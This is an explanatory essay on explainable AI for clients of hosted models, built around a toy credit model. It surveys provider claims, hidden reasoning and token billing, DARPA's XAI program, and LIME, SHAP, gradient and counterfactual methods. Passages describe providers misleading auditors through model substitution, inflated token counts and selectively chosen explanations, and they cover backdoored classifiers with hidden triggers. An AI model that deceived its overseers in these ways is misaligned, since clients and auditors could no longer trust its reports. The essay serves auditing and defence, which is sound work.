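# Explainable AI and accountability: what explanations can tell a client about a hosted model

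## What a client of a hosted model can see

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that develops methods for explaining a machine-learning model's outputs in terms people can understand. The field exists because most modern models turn inputs into outputs using a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can look up what a single weight means. An explanation method gives a shorter account, such as that an applicant's low income counted against a loan. Much of the interest in these methods comes from law and policy, where people hope that someone who knows why a decision went against her can contest it or do better next time.

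A hosted model runs on the machines of its provider, the organisation that operates the model and makes claims about it. The client is the person or firm that uses the model over a network. The decision subject is the person an output concerns, if there is one, and may never deal with the provider. A complicated model is hard to understand even for someone who has its weights. The client of a hosted model does not have them, and nearly everything it learns about the model, including explanations, comes through the provider.

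A small example will serve throughout. A lender rents a credit model from a provider. The model takes three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a high income, is under 60, and has savings. It approves an application only if income is high and the applicant is under 60. It ignores savings. An applicant who has a high income, is over 60 and has no savings applies for a loan, and the model rejects the application. The lender is the client, the applicant is the decision subject, and neither knows the rule. Real credit models are far larger. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such systems typically describe a person by dozens or hundreds of features. The small model is useful here because the reader knows the rule the client is trying to find out.

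### What reaches the client and what stays behind

A credit model returns a decision or a score to the client, and a language model returns text with some usage data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division document about their services. All four return a usage record that counts the tokens in each request and response. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and providers charge by them. The four also offer some control over which region serves a request, and citations for answers that draw on retrieved documents. Both features give the client less information than it might expect, because the regional record shows where the provider admitted and routed a request but not which hardware ran it, and the model itself generates the citations.

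Sometimes the client also receives the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, usually as a logarithm. These token probabilities are a rough measure of the model's confidence, and they give an outside tester much more information than the text alone. Their availability varies. OpenAI warns in its reference page *Create chat completion* that support for request parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a contributor quoted an error message that rules out token probabilities for reasoning models. The user who opened another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when requesting answers in a fixed data format. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's general policy, but these suggest that a provider can withdraw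 the token probabilities a client's checks depend on.

Reasoning models write a long working text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. The large providers withhold this trace from clients, although it seems the natural place to find out why a model produced a given output. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. The client gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. Both come with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the client can pass back in later turns but cannot read. On several models, a request that tries to draw the reasoning out in the answer text may be refused. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and supplies a summary only to clients who ask for one. Google likewise offers optional summaries and encrypted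 signatures.

The client does not see the weights, the training data, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the client's input), any filters on inputs and outputs, or any routing that sends requests to different models. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why providers hide the internal steps of a language-model service. Raw traces are long and noisy. They also reveal methods that a competitor could copy or an attacker could exploit. Finally, hiding the internals lets a provider change the model, the prompts or the tools without changing the interface its customers have built on. The client may therefore see no sign that anything has changed.

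A filter can produce an output that the model did not. Ansari found that the four vendors each design their filters differently. Amazon sells a configurable filter, and OpenAI offers a free classifier that the client must call separately. Google lets the client set thresholds for four categories of harm but keeps some other filters fixed. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and marks refusals in the response. When a filter produces an output without marking it, an explanation of the model's reasoning would describe the wrong component.

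The client has only query access, which means it can send inputs and see outputs. Bordt and colleagues describe an examiner in this position, who may ask what the decision would be for any hypothetical person while the provider computes the answer in private. She knows which variables the model takes as input, but can't see the decision function, the source code or the training data. This access is still useful. Without any explanation from the provider, the lender can resubmit the refused applicant's details with only the age changed and see the decision change from refusal to approval.

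### Four kinds of claim

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and argument. One of their examples is a user who wants to check a translation system's promised privacy protection before giving it sensitive documents. They argue that outsiders are often poorly placed to make such checks. The difficulty depends on what the provider claims, and the claims that matter to a client fall into four kinds.

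An identity claim is a provider's statement about which model it is serving. The provider of the credit model might say that every application goes to the version the lender tested before signing. Model substitution means serving a different model, or a compressed version, while advertising the original. Ansari lists lying about the deployed model's identity among the threats that arise when the provider is the adversary.

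A reason claim states why a model produced a particular output, for example that it refused an applicant because she is over 60. Explanation methods produce claims of this kind.

Property claims, such as "the model ignores age," are about the model as a whole. In the example, that claim is false. A property claim covers every applicant the model might see, so it is much stronger than a statement about one refusal. Providers often support property claims with evaluation results, and some cloud services offer tools that run the evaluations and report the scores. Ansari observes that these reports are descriptive, that no vendor in the survey signs them cryptographically, and that their value depends on the honesty of whoever produces them.

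The fourth kind, the work claim, is the provider's statement of how much computation it did and charged for. It matters most with reasoning models, where the client pays for text it cannot see. *Reasoning models* prints a sample usage record in which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a call to another OpenAI model with 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. If the reasoning uses up the client's token limit, the client can pay for it and receive no visible answer. Google also bases its price on the full reasoning, although it sends the client only a summary. Sun and colleagues found between about 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every visible one on four OpenAI models of the time.

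They also set out what a provider could gain. In a simplified form of their model, let N be the number of hidden tokens the model generated and R the number the provider reports. Let a be the unit value of tokens from the advertised model and s that of tokens from the model the provider really ran. The client pays for R × a, the provider bears the cost of N × s, and the extra profit is

P = R × a − N × s.

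An honest provider reports the true count (R = N) and serves the model it claims to serve (s = a), so P is zero. The provider can raise P by overstating the count, which makes the work claim false, or by serving a cheaper model, which makes the identity claim false. The client sees its own request, the final answer and the figures the provider reports. Sun and colleagues attribute the risk to profit motives and opacity rather than to malice.

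A client working alone has little basis for estimating the true count. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose traces are visible. On each of four datasets, the prediction came within 25% of the true length in fewer than a third of cases. *CoIn* (2025) reports detecting inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%, but its method relies on a trusted third-party auditor.

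### Three questions to ask of an explanation

Suppose the provider tells the lender that the model rejected the applicant because she has no savings. The lender needs separate answers to three questions before relying on this explanation.

1. Is the explanation true of some model?
2. Did that model produce the output?
3. Would a true explanation establish what the provider claims?

The savings explanation is false of the model in the example, which ignores savings. It would be true of a different model that approves applicants with a high income and savings and ignores age. That model would also refuse this applicant. A provider could run a sound explanation method on it, report the result unaltered, and give the lender an explanation that passes every test against the model it came from. The only problem is that this model did not produce the refusal, and studying the explanation more closely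 will not reveal that.

An explanation can fail on the third question even when everything else is in order. Suppose the model also refuses an applicant who is under 60 and has a low income, and the explanation "because his income is low" is true of the model that made the decision. If the provider offers this explanation as evidence that the model ignores age, it doesn't help the lender check that claim. The explanation is meant to hold only for this applicant and others similar to him, while the claim is about all applicants. The popular methods LIME and SHAP (the latter built on Shapley values from game theory) also explain single outputs in this way. For work claims, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a refusal would not help the lender check a bill.

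Reasoning summaries raise the same questions. A summary may not accurately reflect the trace, which in turn may not reflect what the model computed. The encrypted copy that Anthropic returns does not let the client check either. According to Ansari, such signatures let the provider's own systems confirm that reasoning came from its model and has not changed since, but they do not let a third party verify its origin.

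### Who gains from the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones, a distinction that much of the technical literature had overlooked. In a cooperative setting, everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model or a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer with the doctors who will use it. A misleading explanation would hurt the people who made it. In an adversarial setting, interests conflict, and their standard example is a bank that has refused a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory. The bank can foresee this, so it has reason to give an explanation that leaves her nothing to contest.

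Their analysis treats the firm that builds the system and the firm that uses it as one party because their interests usually align. That assumption is less safe with a hosted model. The lender may badly want to know whether the model it rents penalises age, since the lender will face the applicant, while the provider wants to keep the contract. But once the lender passes the explanation on to the applicant, the lender gains if it sounds reasonable. The same sentence about savings can therefore serve different interests as it passes from provider to lender to applicant. The two firms can also be on good terms for years and become adversaries on the day a complaint arrives.

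A client who gets an explanation from the provider is relying on the provider's word. Bordt and colleagues compare such explanations with evidence in court, where we expect witnesses to tell the truth, and argue that we can't expect the same here. Part of the problem is that a complicated model often has no single true reason for an output. The provider can choose the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the reference data (the inputs with which the method compares the case in hand). Different choices give different explanations, so the provider can pick a flattering one without saying anything false.

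A provider that expects to keep giving explanations to the same lender has some incentive to be candid, because it has a reputation to lose, but it has little incentive to be candid with an applicant who receives only one explanation. Reputation encourages candor only if someone can test the explanations and notice when they fail.

A client can instead compute its own explanation from its own queries. The lender, rather than the provider, then chooses the inputs, the method and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner with query access should ignore the supplied explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates across groups. They add that how much query access can establish is still a research question. The provider also answers the lender's test queries, so an explanation computed from those answers describes whatever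 system produced them, which may not be the model that refused the applicant last week. The applicant usually cannot run even that test and has to rely on the lender's account of what the provider said.

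## What DARPA's explainable AI program set out to do and what it tested

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It funded new explanation methods and experiments on whether those methods helped people. In some experiments, the researchers knew exactly how the system behaved, so they could tell whether an explanation had helped someone understand it correctly. The lender in the credit example doesn't have that knowledge of its model. The lender also can't assume, as the program did, that whoever builds the system wants its user to understand it.

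### The user DARPA had in mind

DARPA presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016. In the slides for that meeting, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) argued that users would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their new AI partners. Users would want to know why a system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. A statement of when a system fails is a property claim, so DARPA was asking for much more than explanations of single outputs.

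The word "appropriately" matters because appropriate trust includes distrust. A user who overrides a system that is about to fail has understood it as well as one who follows it when it is right. If the goal were simply more trust, a persuasive false explanation would serve it. Some later statements of the goal omit the word, including the one Clancey quotes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, which says that end users should "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

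*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two typical users: an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. These users correspond to the program's two challenge areas, data analysis and autonomy. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency chose these areas because they pair two important kinds of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), with two military needs.

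Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams from universities and companies built explainable models and interfaces for presenting the explanations. Gunning had told bidders to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year per team. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator. A literature review written for the program, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a bibliography of about sixty pages.

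The psychology team also developed a model of how explanations help users. In this model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning her understanding of how the system behaves. A better mental model lets her perform the task better and judge when to rely on the system.

### Three strategies and a notional trade-off

Gunning and Aha group the technical work under three strategies. Deep explanation modifies a neural network, or adds a second one, so that explanations accompany the decisions. In one version, researchers train the second network much as they would train a system to write image captions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress update with the same title as the earlier slides, gives the example of a system that identifies a downy woodpecker, with the explanation that the bird is black and white and has a red spot on its crown. The second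 network can learn to write such sentences without identifying the features that the first network used, so an explanation can describe the bird correctly but be wrong about how the first network classified it.

The second strategy, interpretable models, uses learning techniques whose results have a structure that people can follow, such as a set of rules or a model of cause and effect. In the third, model induction, the researcher experiments on the original model as a black box and fits a simpler, explainable model to the results. A client with query access can attempt model induction without the provider's help. The other strategies require building the system differently, which only the provider of a hosted model can do.

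DARPA hoped to reduce a supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In Gunning and Aha's graph of the trade-off, deep learning ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees rank the reverse. They call the graph notional, meaning it illustrates a general impression rather than measurements.

Some of the program's own results are evidence against the trade-off. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from late in the program, describes a Berkeley technique called guided zoom, which compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the classifier acquired in training and corrects some mistaken first guesses. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from the team led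 by the University of Texas at Dallas, which placed an interpretable probabilistic model on top of a neural network that recognises cooking activities in video. The combination made slightly fewer labelling errors than the network alone. However, the explanations come from the upper model and do not cover why the network underneath detected, for example, an orange.

### What the evaluations measured

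Gunning and Aha argue that researchers must judge an explanation by how well it helps a person, which requires psychological experiments. Their framework includes the user's satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust. Researchers could measure satisfaction by asking participants for ratings, and test their mental models by asking them to predict what the system would do in new situations. Task performance meant success at the job the system was meant to support, and appropriate trust meant knowing when to follow its recommendations and when to ignore them.

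The plan called for comparing four conditions:

- the explainable system with its explanations;
- the same system without them;
- the same system with only part of its explanations;
- a conventional system that offers none.

In the framework, users rate an explanation's accuracy as part of their satisfaction with it. A separate category, explanation goodness, covers how well features of the explanation meet preset criteria. Those criteria could have included truth, but Gunning and Aha name no measure that directly compares an explanation with what the model computed.

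The teams that built the systems also had a large part in testing them. In the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory supplied a template, and each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment. This is sensible for early research, but if a commercial provider tested its explanations this way, the evaluation would not be independent.

### When explanations helped

Turek reports that 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. About 10,800 did so unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900. He gives general conclusions but no effect sizes. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the system was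 wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

That last finding is a problem for a client, because the explanations that would help the lender most are those that show the model's mistakes, and a provider that wants to keep its contract has the least reason to supply them.

The team led by Charles River Analytics tested whether explanations helped people work with a flawed AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a small custom game, based on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players could fight alone or hand over some units to an AI helper. The researchers deliberately built the helper to do badly in about a third of the rounds. Under one hidden rule, it stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played without the helper,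 then with it, and then again after studying explanations of its actions. Their mental models and scores improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Some participants learned to lure enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that the helper would keep fighting.

This is good evidence that true explanations can help people manage a flawed system, but the result took considerable effort. Participants received a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud before exploring on their own. Even so, several dismissed the AI as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. These participants were judging plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whereas a client needs faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation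 matches what the model does.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a theory that fits this behaviour, in which people expect an AI to decide as they would and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. In a preregistered study of image classification, the theory matched how participants predicted the AI's answers. Shafto also led the program's team at Rutgers University, which worked with GE Healthcare and had an encouraging result with a method that explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing examples the system had learned from. According to Turek, radiologists in a user study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition.

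Results also depended on the form of the explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an experiment with 124 participants who watched a game-playing agent. Some saw maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent, some saw bars showing the score it predicted, and others saw both or neither. Some displays had clear strengths, but none was best overall.

Druce and colleagues also could not explain an agent they had trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent appeared to play cleverly, but their method kept producing explanations that made no sense. They spent a long time debugging the method before they suspected the agent. They then removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited. The agent's score collapsed each time, because it had memorised good moves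 for familiar positions and learned no general rule. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) quotes the scholar Adamson, who holds that DARPA's program fundamentally assumed that researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained. This agent's moves had no explanation beyond its training, which Druce and colleagues discovered because they distrusted their own explanations and could alter the game.

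### What changes when the supplier is dishonest

Gunning's 2017 update includes a press headline about "DARPA's mission to make an accountable AI." Turek counts policymakers and regulators among the people explanations should serve, since they need to know that a system's decisions meet legal requirements. But the findings he reports concern people using a system to do a task. Someone trying to hold a supplier to account is in a different position, because the supplier may prefer that she not understand the system.

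The program's researchers also studied false explanations. Nourani and colleagues asked participants recruited online to answer yes/no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut an orange on a plate. One group worked without AI help, and a second saw only the AI's answers. A third saw the answers with the system's real explanations, which highlighted relevant parts of the video and showed which objects and actions the system had detected. A fourth saw the answers with explanations the researchers had taken from other questions. The AI's answers were the same for every group that saw them, and 16 of the 20 were correct. Participants with false explanations performed significantly worse than those with true explanations, and also worse than those with none. They also agreed with the AI less often.

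So a false explanation can do more harm than no explanation, which gives a builder who wants its users to do well a reason to be truthful. The experiment is weaker evidence about dishonest builders. The researchers had checked that the borrowed explanations were not accidentally helpful, so a participant who looked at the highlighted part of the video would often find nothing relevant there. A provider trying to mislead would choose a plausible explanation, such as a lack of savings as the reason for refusing a loan, and the lender would have no video to check it against.

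Other researchers close to the program tested whether explanations were true. For example, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found direct experimental support for only 3 of 46 published claims based on maps meant to show which parts of the screen influence a game-playing agent. Jensen was a member of the Charles River team. But these researchers were examining honest mistakes by people who had nothing to gain from them.

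The program's work on poisoned classifiers came closest to the case of a hostile builder. These classifiers contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes them err whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. Turek describes a Carnegie Mellon University tool that lets a person generate altered images, look for a possible trigger and test it on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person with this tool outperformed automated detection systems working alone. The investigator produces her own evidence and does not need an account from whoever planted the flaw. Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner facing an uncooperative provider do the same.

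A defender of the program could reply that its aim of appropriate trust already covers the problem, because trust is appropriate only if the explanations behind it are correct. A user who believes a false explanation will predict the system wrongly and rely on it at the wrong times. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) justifies testing users' predictions on the grounds that explanations shape mental models, so a user's success at predicting an AI also measures how well the explanation worked. The StarCraft study shows that this can succeed, since a false account of the helper's failures would have been a poor guide to when to use it.

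A prediction test can miss a false explanation, although the reply is right about the aim. Suppose the lender believes that the credit model requires a high income and savings, when it actually requires a high income and an age under 60. Three yes/no inputs make eight kinds of applicant, and the two rules disagree on only two of them: high-income applicants who are under 60 without savings, and those who are 60 or older with savings. The test has to include these applicants to expose the error. Even then, the lender would score 75% on a test covering each kind once, and higher if most of the test applicants had low incomes, because both rules reject everyone with a low income. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, who studied 69 participants, likewise warn that traditional ways of scoring predictions can give misleading results.

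The tester must also know how the system actually behaves, and must test the same system that people will use. The program's teams could ensure both because they had built or trained the systems. But a provider could let the lender practise on one model until the lender trusted it appropriately, and then serve a different one.

### Later uses and recent user studies

DARPA planned to end the program by delivering a library of software toolkits for other developers to use. Turek's slides show that the methods were already being used for more than explaining decisions to users. Guided zoom corrected a classifier's errors, and the backdoor work contributed to TrojAI, a separate US intelligence research program on poisoned models. In a Berkeley project on self-driving cars, people gave the system written rules as advice, which Turek reports raised users' trust significantly more than explanations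 alone. An operator who can correct a system has less need to accept its explanations without evidence, but few clients of a hosted model can change how it decides.

Recent user studies are closer to the lender's situation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, used a loan-application task to compare several styles of explanation. Feature-based explanations show how much each input counted. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance that the model would have approved the applicant if she had been under 60. According to a summary by their research group, CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), feature-based explanations did not make participants' decisions more accurate. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but when the AI's predictions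 were correct, counterfactuals increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking did no better than the others, so a lender could not count on solving the problem by choosing more reflective loan officers.

A designer would want users to rely more on correct predictions. The danger is that they over-rely on the system, following it even when it is wrong. Nourani and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bussone and others of a clinical decision support system. In that study, more detailed explanations increased users' trust but could also lead them to over-rely on the system, while less detailed ones made them fall back on their own judgement. The provider of a hosted model decides how much detail to send, so it has some influence over how heavily its client relies on the model, whether or not the explanations are true.

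## How the main explanation methods work

Feature-based and counterfactual explanations are both calculated, and someone must choose the settings for each calculation. The methods below are post-hoc, meaning that they explain an output after the model has produced it, and local, meaning that each run explains one output. The credit model is small enough to work through by hand. It outputs 1 (approval) for applicants who have a high income and are under 60, and 0 (refusal) for everyone else. The refused applicant has a high income and no savings, but is over 60, so the output is 0.

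### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to treat the original model as a black box, so it needs outputs but no weights. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input by features a person can understand, such as the presence of each word in a text.
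2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching random sets of features off.
3. Query the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, allowing it only a few features.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, for an input x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

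L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here f is the original model, z runs over the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The credit model has only eight possible inputs, so the lender can query all of them and needs no random sample. If each changed feature divides a copy's weight by four, a linear fit with a constant term gives coefficients of −0.8 for age, +0.2 for income and 0 for savings. Each coefficient is the effect of keeping the applicant's own value instead of switching it. If all eight inputs have equal weight, the coefficients become −0.5 for age and +0.5 for income. Both fits are computed correctly, but they use neighbourhoods of different sizes, and nothing in the credit model determines which size is right.

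The first fit is also only "local", so it can be wrong about people who differ from the applicant. It predicts 0.04 for the applicant herself, whose true output is 0, and 0.84 for the same person under 60, whose true output is 1. For someone under 60 with a low income it predicts 0.64, although the true output is 0, a refusal. A loan officer who applied the explanation to that person would wrongly expect an approval. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

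The best example in the LIME paper is the debugging of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of test posts, which gave no hint of a problem, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

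An explanation of this form cannot capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no single patch of the image is responsible, so hiding patches will not reveal the reason. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *ExpProof* that when an input is far from the point at which the decision changes, any reasonable neighbourhood of it contains only one outcome, which leaves the linear model nothing to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to noise from sampling the random copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

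### Shapley values and reference data

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For an explanation, the features are the members and the model's output is the winnings. A feature's contribution usually depends on which other features are already in place, so the method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For d features, the value for feature i is

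φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The difficult term is v(S), the output when only the features in S are present, because the credit model can't process an application with no age on it. The usual solution is to fill in the missing features from reference data. The explanation then accounts for the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the reference.

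For the refused applicant, the results depend entirely on the comparison:

| Reference applicant | Output for the reference | Age | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, under 60 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, under 60 | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Anyone over 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the reference applicant has a low income and is under 60, so the model refuses him. Switching his income to high produces an approval, and then switching his age changes the result back to a refusal, so in this order income receives +1 and age −1. If his age changes first, neither switch affects the output. The two orders count equally, so income averages +1/2 and age −1/2. In the last row, the reference applicant is as old as the applicant, so age can't explain any difference between them.

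All three rows give exact Shapley values. If a lender is told that age contributed nothing to the refusal, that value is correct for a comparison with other people over 60. In practice, the reference data usually contain many people, and the method averages over them. If the reference data contain one of each of the eight kinds of applicant, age receives −3/8 and income +1/8. These add up to −1/4, the difference between the applicant's output of 0 and the average output of 1/4.

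Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known set of tools for computing these values. They showed that several existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form, and that only Shapley values give this form three properties together: the contributions add up to the output being explained, a missing feature receives a value of zero, and a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it leaves the choice of v open. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard this as often the most consequential choice.

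Once the reference data is chosen, there are still two ways to fill in a missing feature. The first draws its value from everyone in the data, regardless of the features already in place. The second draws only from people who match the applicant on those features. The two methods agree when the features are independent but can differ greatly when they are not. Suppose that everyone in the data has a high income, half are under 60, and everyone under 60 has savings while no one else does. Under the first method, age receives −1/2 and savings 0. Under the second, each receives −1/4, even though the model ignores savings, because everyone without savings is over 60.

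Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the first for almost every purpose, because the second mixes association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the second for risk management, because the first tests the model on combinations that never occur. The first approach shows a lender whether the model uses savings, while the second could lead the lender to accuse the provider wrongly.

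Calculating exact Shapley values for d features requires an output for every set of features, or 2^d sets for each reference input. The lender's three features give eight sets, which is manageable. Twenty features give more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. One shortcut is to sample random orderings of the features. Another is Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if it covers every set. Users normally query only a sample of the sets and accept some error. TreeSHAP is a faster exact method, but it works only on models made of decision trees and uses their structure, so a client without the model can't run it.

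### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software needs a neural network's weights to compute gradients, but it can compute them for every input in a single backward pass, so they require the least computation of any form of attribution.

A plain gradient can miss an important feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the score is 1. Similarly, if a credit score stopped rising above a certain income, the gradient for a rich applicant's income would be zero even though her income had raised her score.

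Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input r to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα.

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r). In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. The reference is again a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image recognition and an all-zero input for text.

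The credit model has only yes/no inputs, so it has no gradient. But its rule can be written as the product h × y, where h stands for high income and y for being under 60, and this product has a gradient if both inputs can vary between 0 and 1. The refused applicant is at h = 1, y = 0. On the line from the low-income reference applicant under 60, h = α and y = 1 − α, with α going from 0 to 1. The income attribution is the integral of 1 − α, or +1/2, and the age attribution is −1/2. The attributions for the other reference applicants also match the table. The two methods do not always agree. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally between the two.

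A client without the weights can estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly in turn. With 100 inputs and 20 points along the line, that takes 2,020 queries. This method works only if the service returns a detailed numerical score. A service that returns only "approved" or "refused" will almost always give the same answer after such a small change.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual search takes an input, a desired output and a measure of distance, and returns the closest altered input that produces the desired output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets this up as a search for the altered input x′ that minimises

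λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d the distance. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

For the refused applicant, the nearest counterfactual changes her age, which is accurate about the model but useless to her as advice. If the lender forbids changes to age, the search can vary only income and savings. That leaves four possible inputs, and the model refuses all of them, so no counterfactual exists. By trying all four, the lender learns that the model refuses anyone over 60, whatever else is on the form.

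The distance measure determines which changes count as small. The 2017 paper recommends dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. Its example shows why such care is needed. A small neural network predicted law students' grades from their race, previous grades and entrance test scores. With a cruder distance measure, the search produced values of 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. When race was held to a valid value, the search produced previous grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

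Counterfactuals can provide evidence of discrimination but not of its absence. If the nearest counterfactual changes a protected attribute such as race, the treatment of that person depends on it. But the model may also use an attribute that the counterfactual leaves unchanged. For a low-income applicant under 60, for example, the nearest counterfactual raises his income and leaves his age alone, although the credit model uses age. The 2017 paper concludes that large-scale statistical analysis is better for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

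Someone with the model's weights can use a standard optimiser to follow gradients to a counterfactual, but a client with only query access has to search by trial. If the features are yes/no and changing one is enough, this takes few queries, since testing each of 100 features takes 100. Trying every pair takes another 4,950.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, start from the problem that readers of a LIME explanation can't tell which other cases it covers. An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies and that nearly always comes with the same output. Formally, a rule A is an anchor for an input x if

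P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ.

The user chooses the distribution of the altered inputs z, and τ is the required precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the rules that reach this precision, the method selects the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of inputs a rule applies to.

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the anchor for the refused applicant is "over 60". The model refuses every applicant over 60, so the anchor's precision is 1, and it covers half of all applicants. "No savings" has a precision of only 3/4. The anchor is more useful to the lender than any of the attributions because it gives a rule and shows whom the rule covers.

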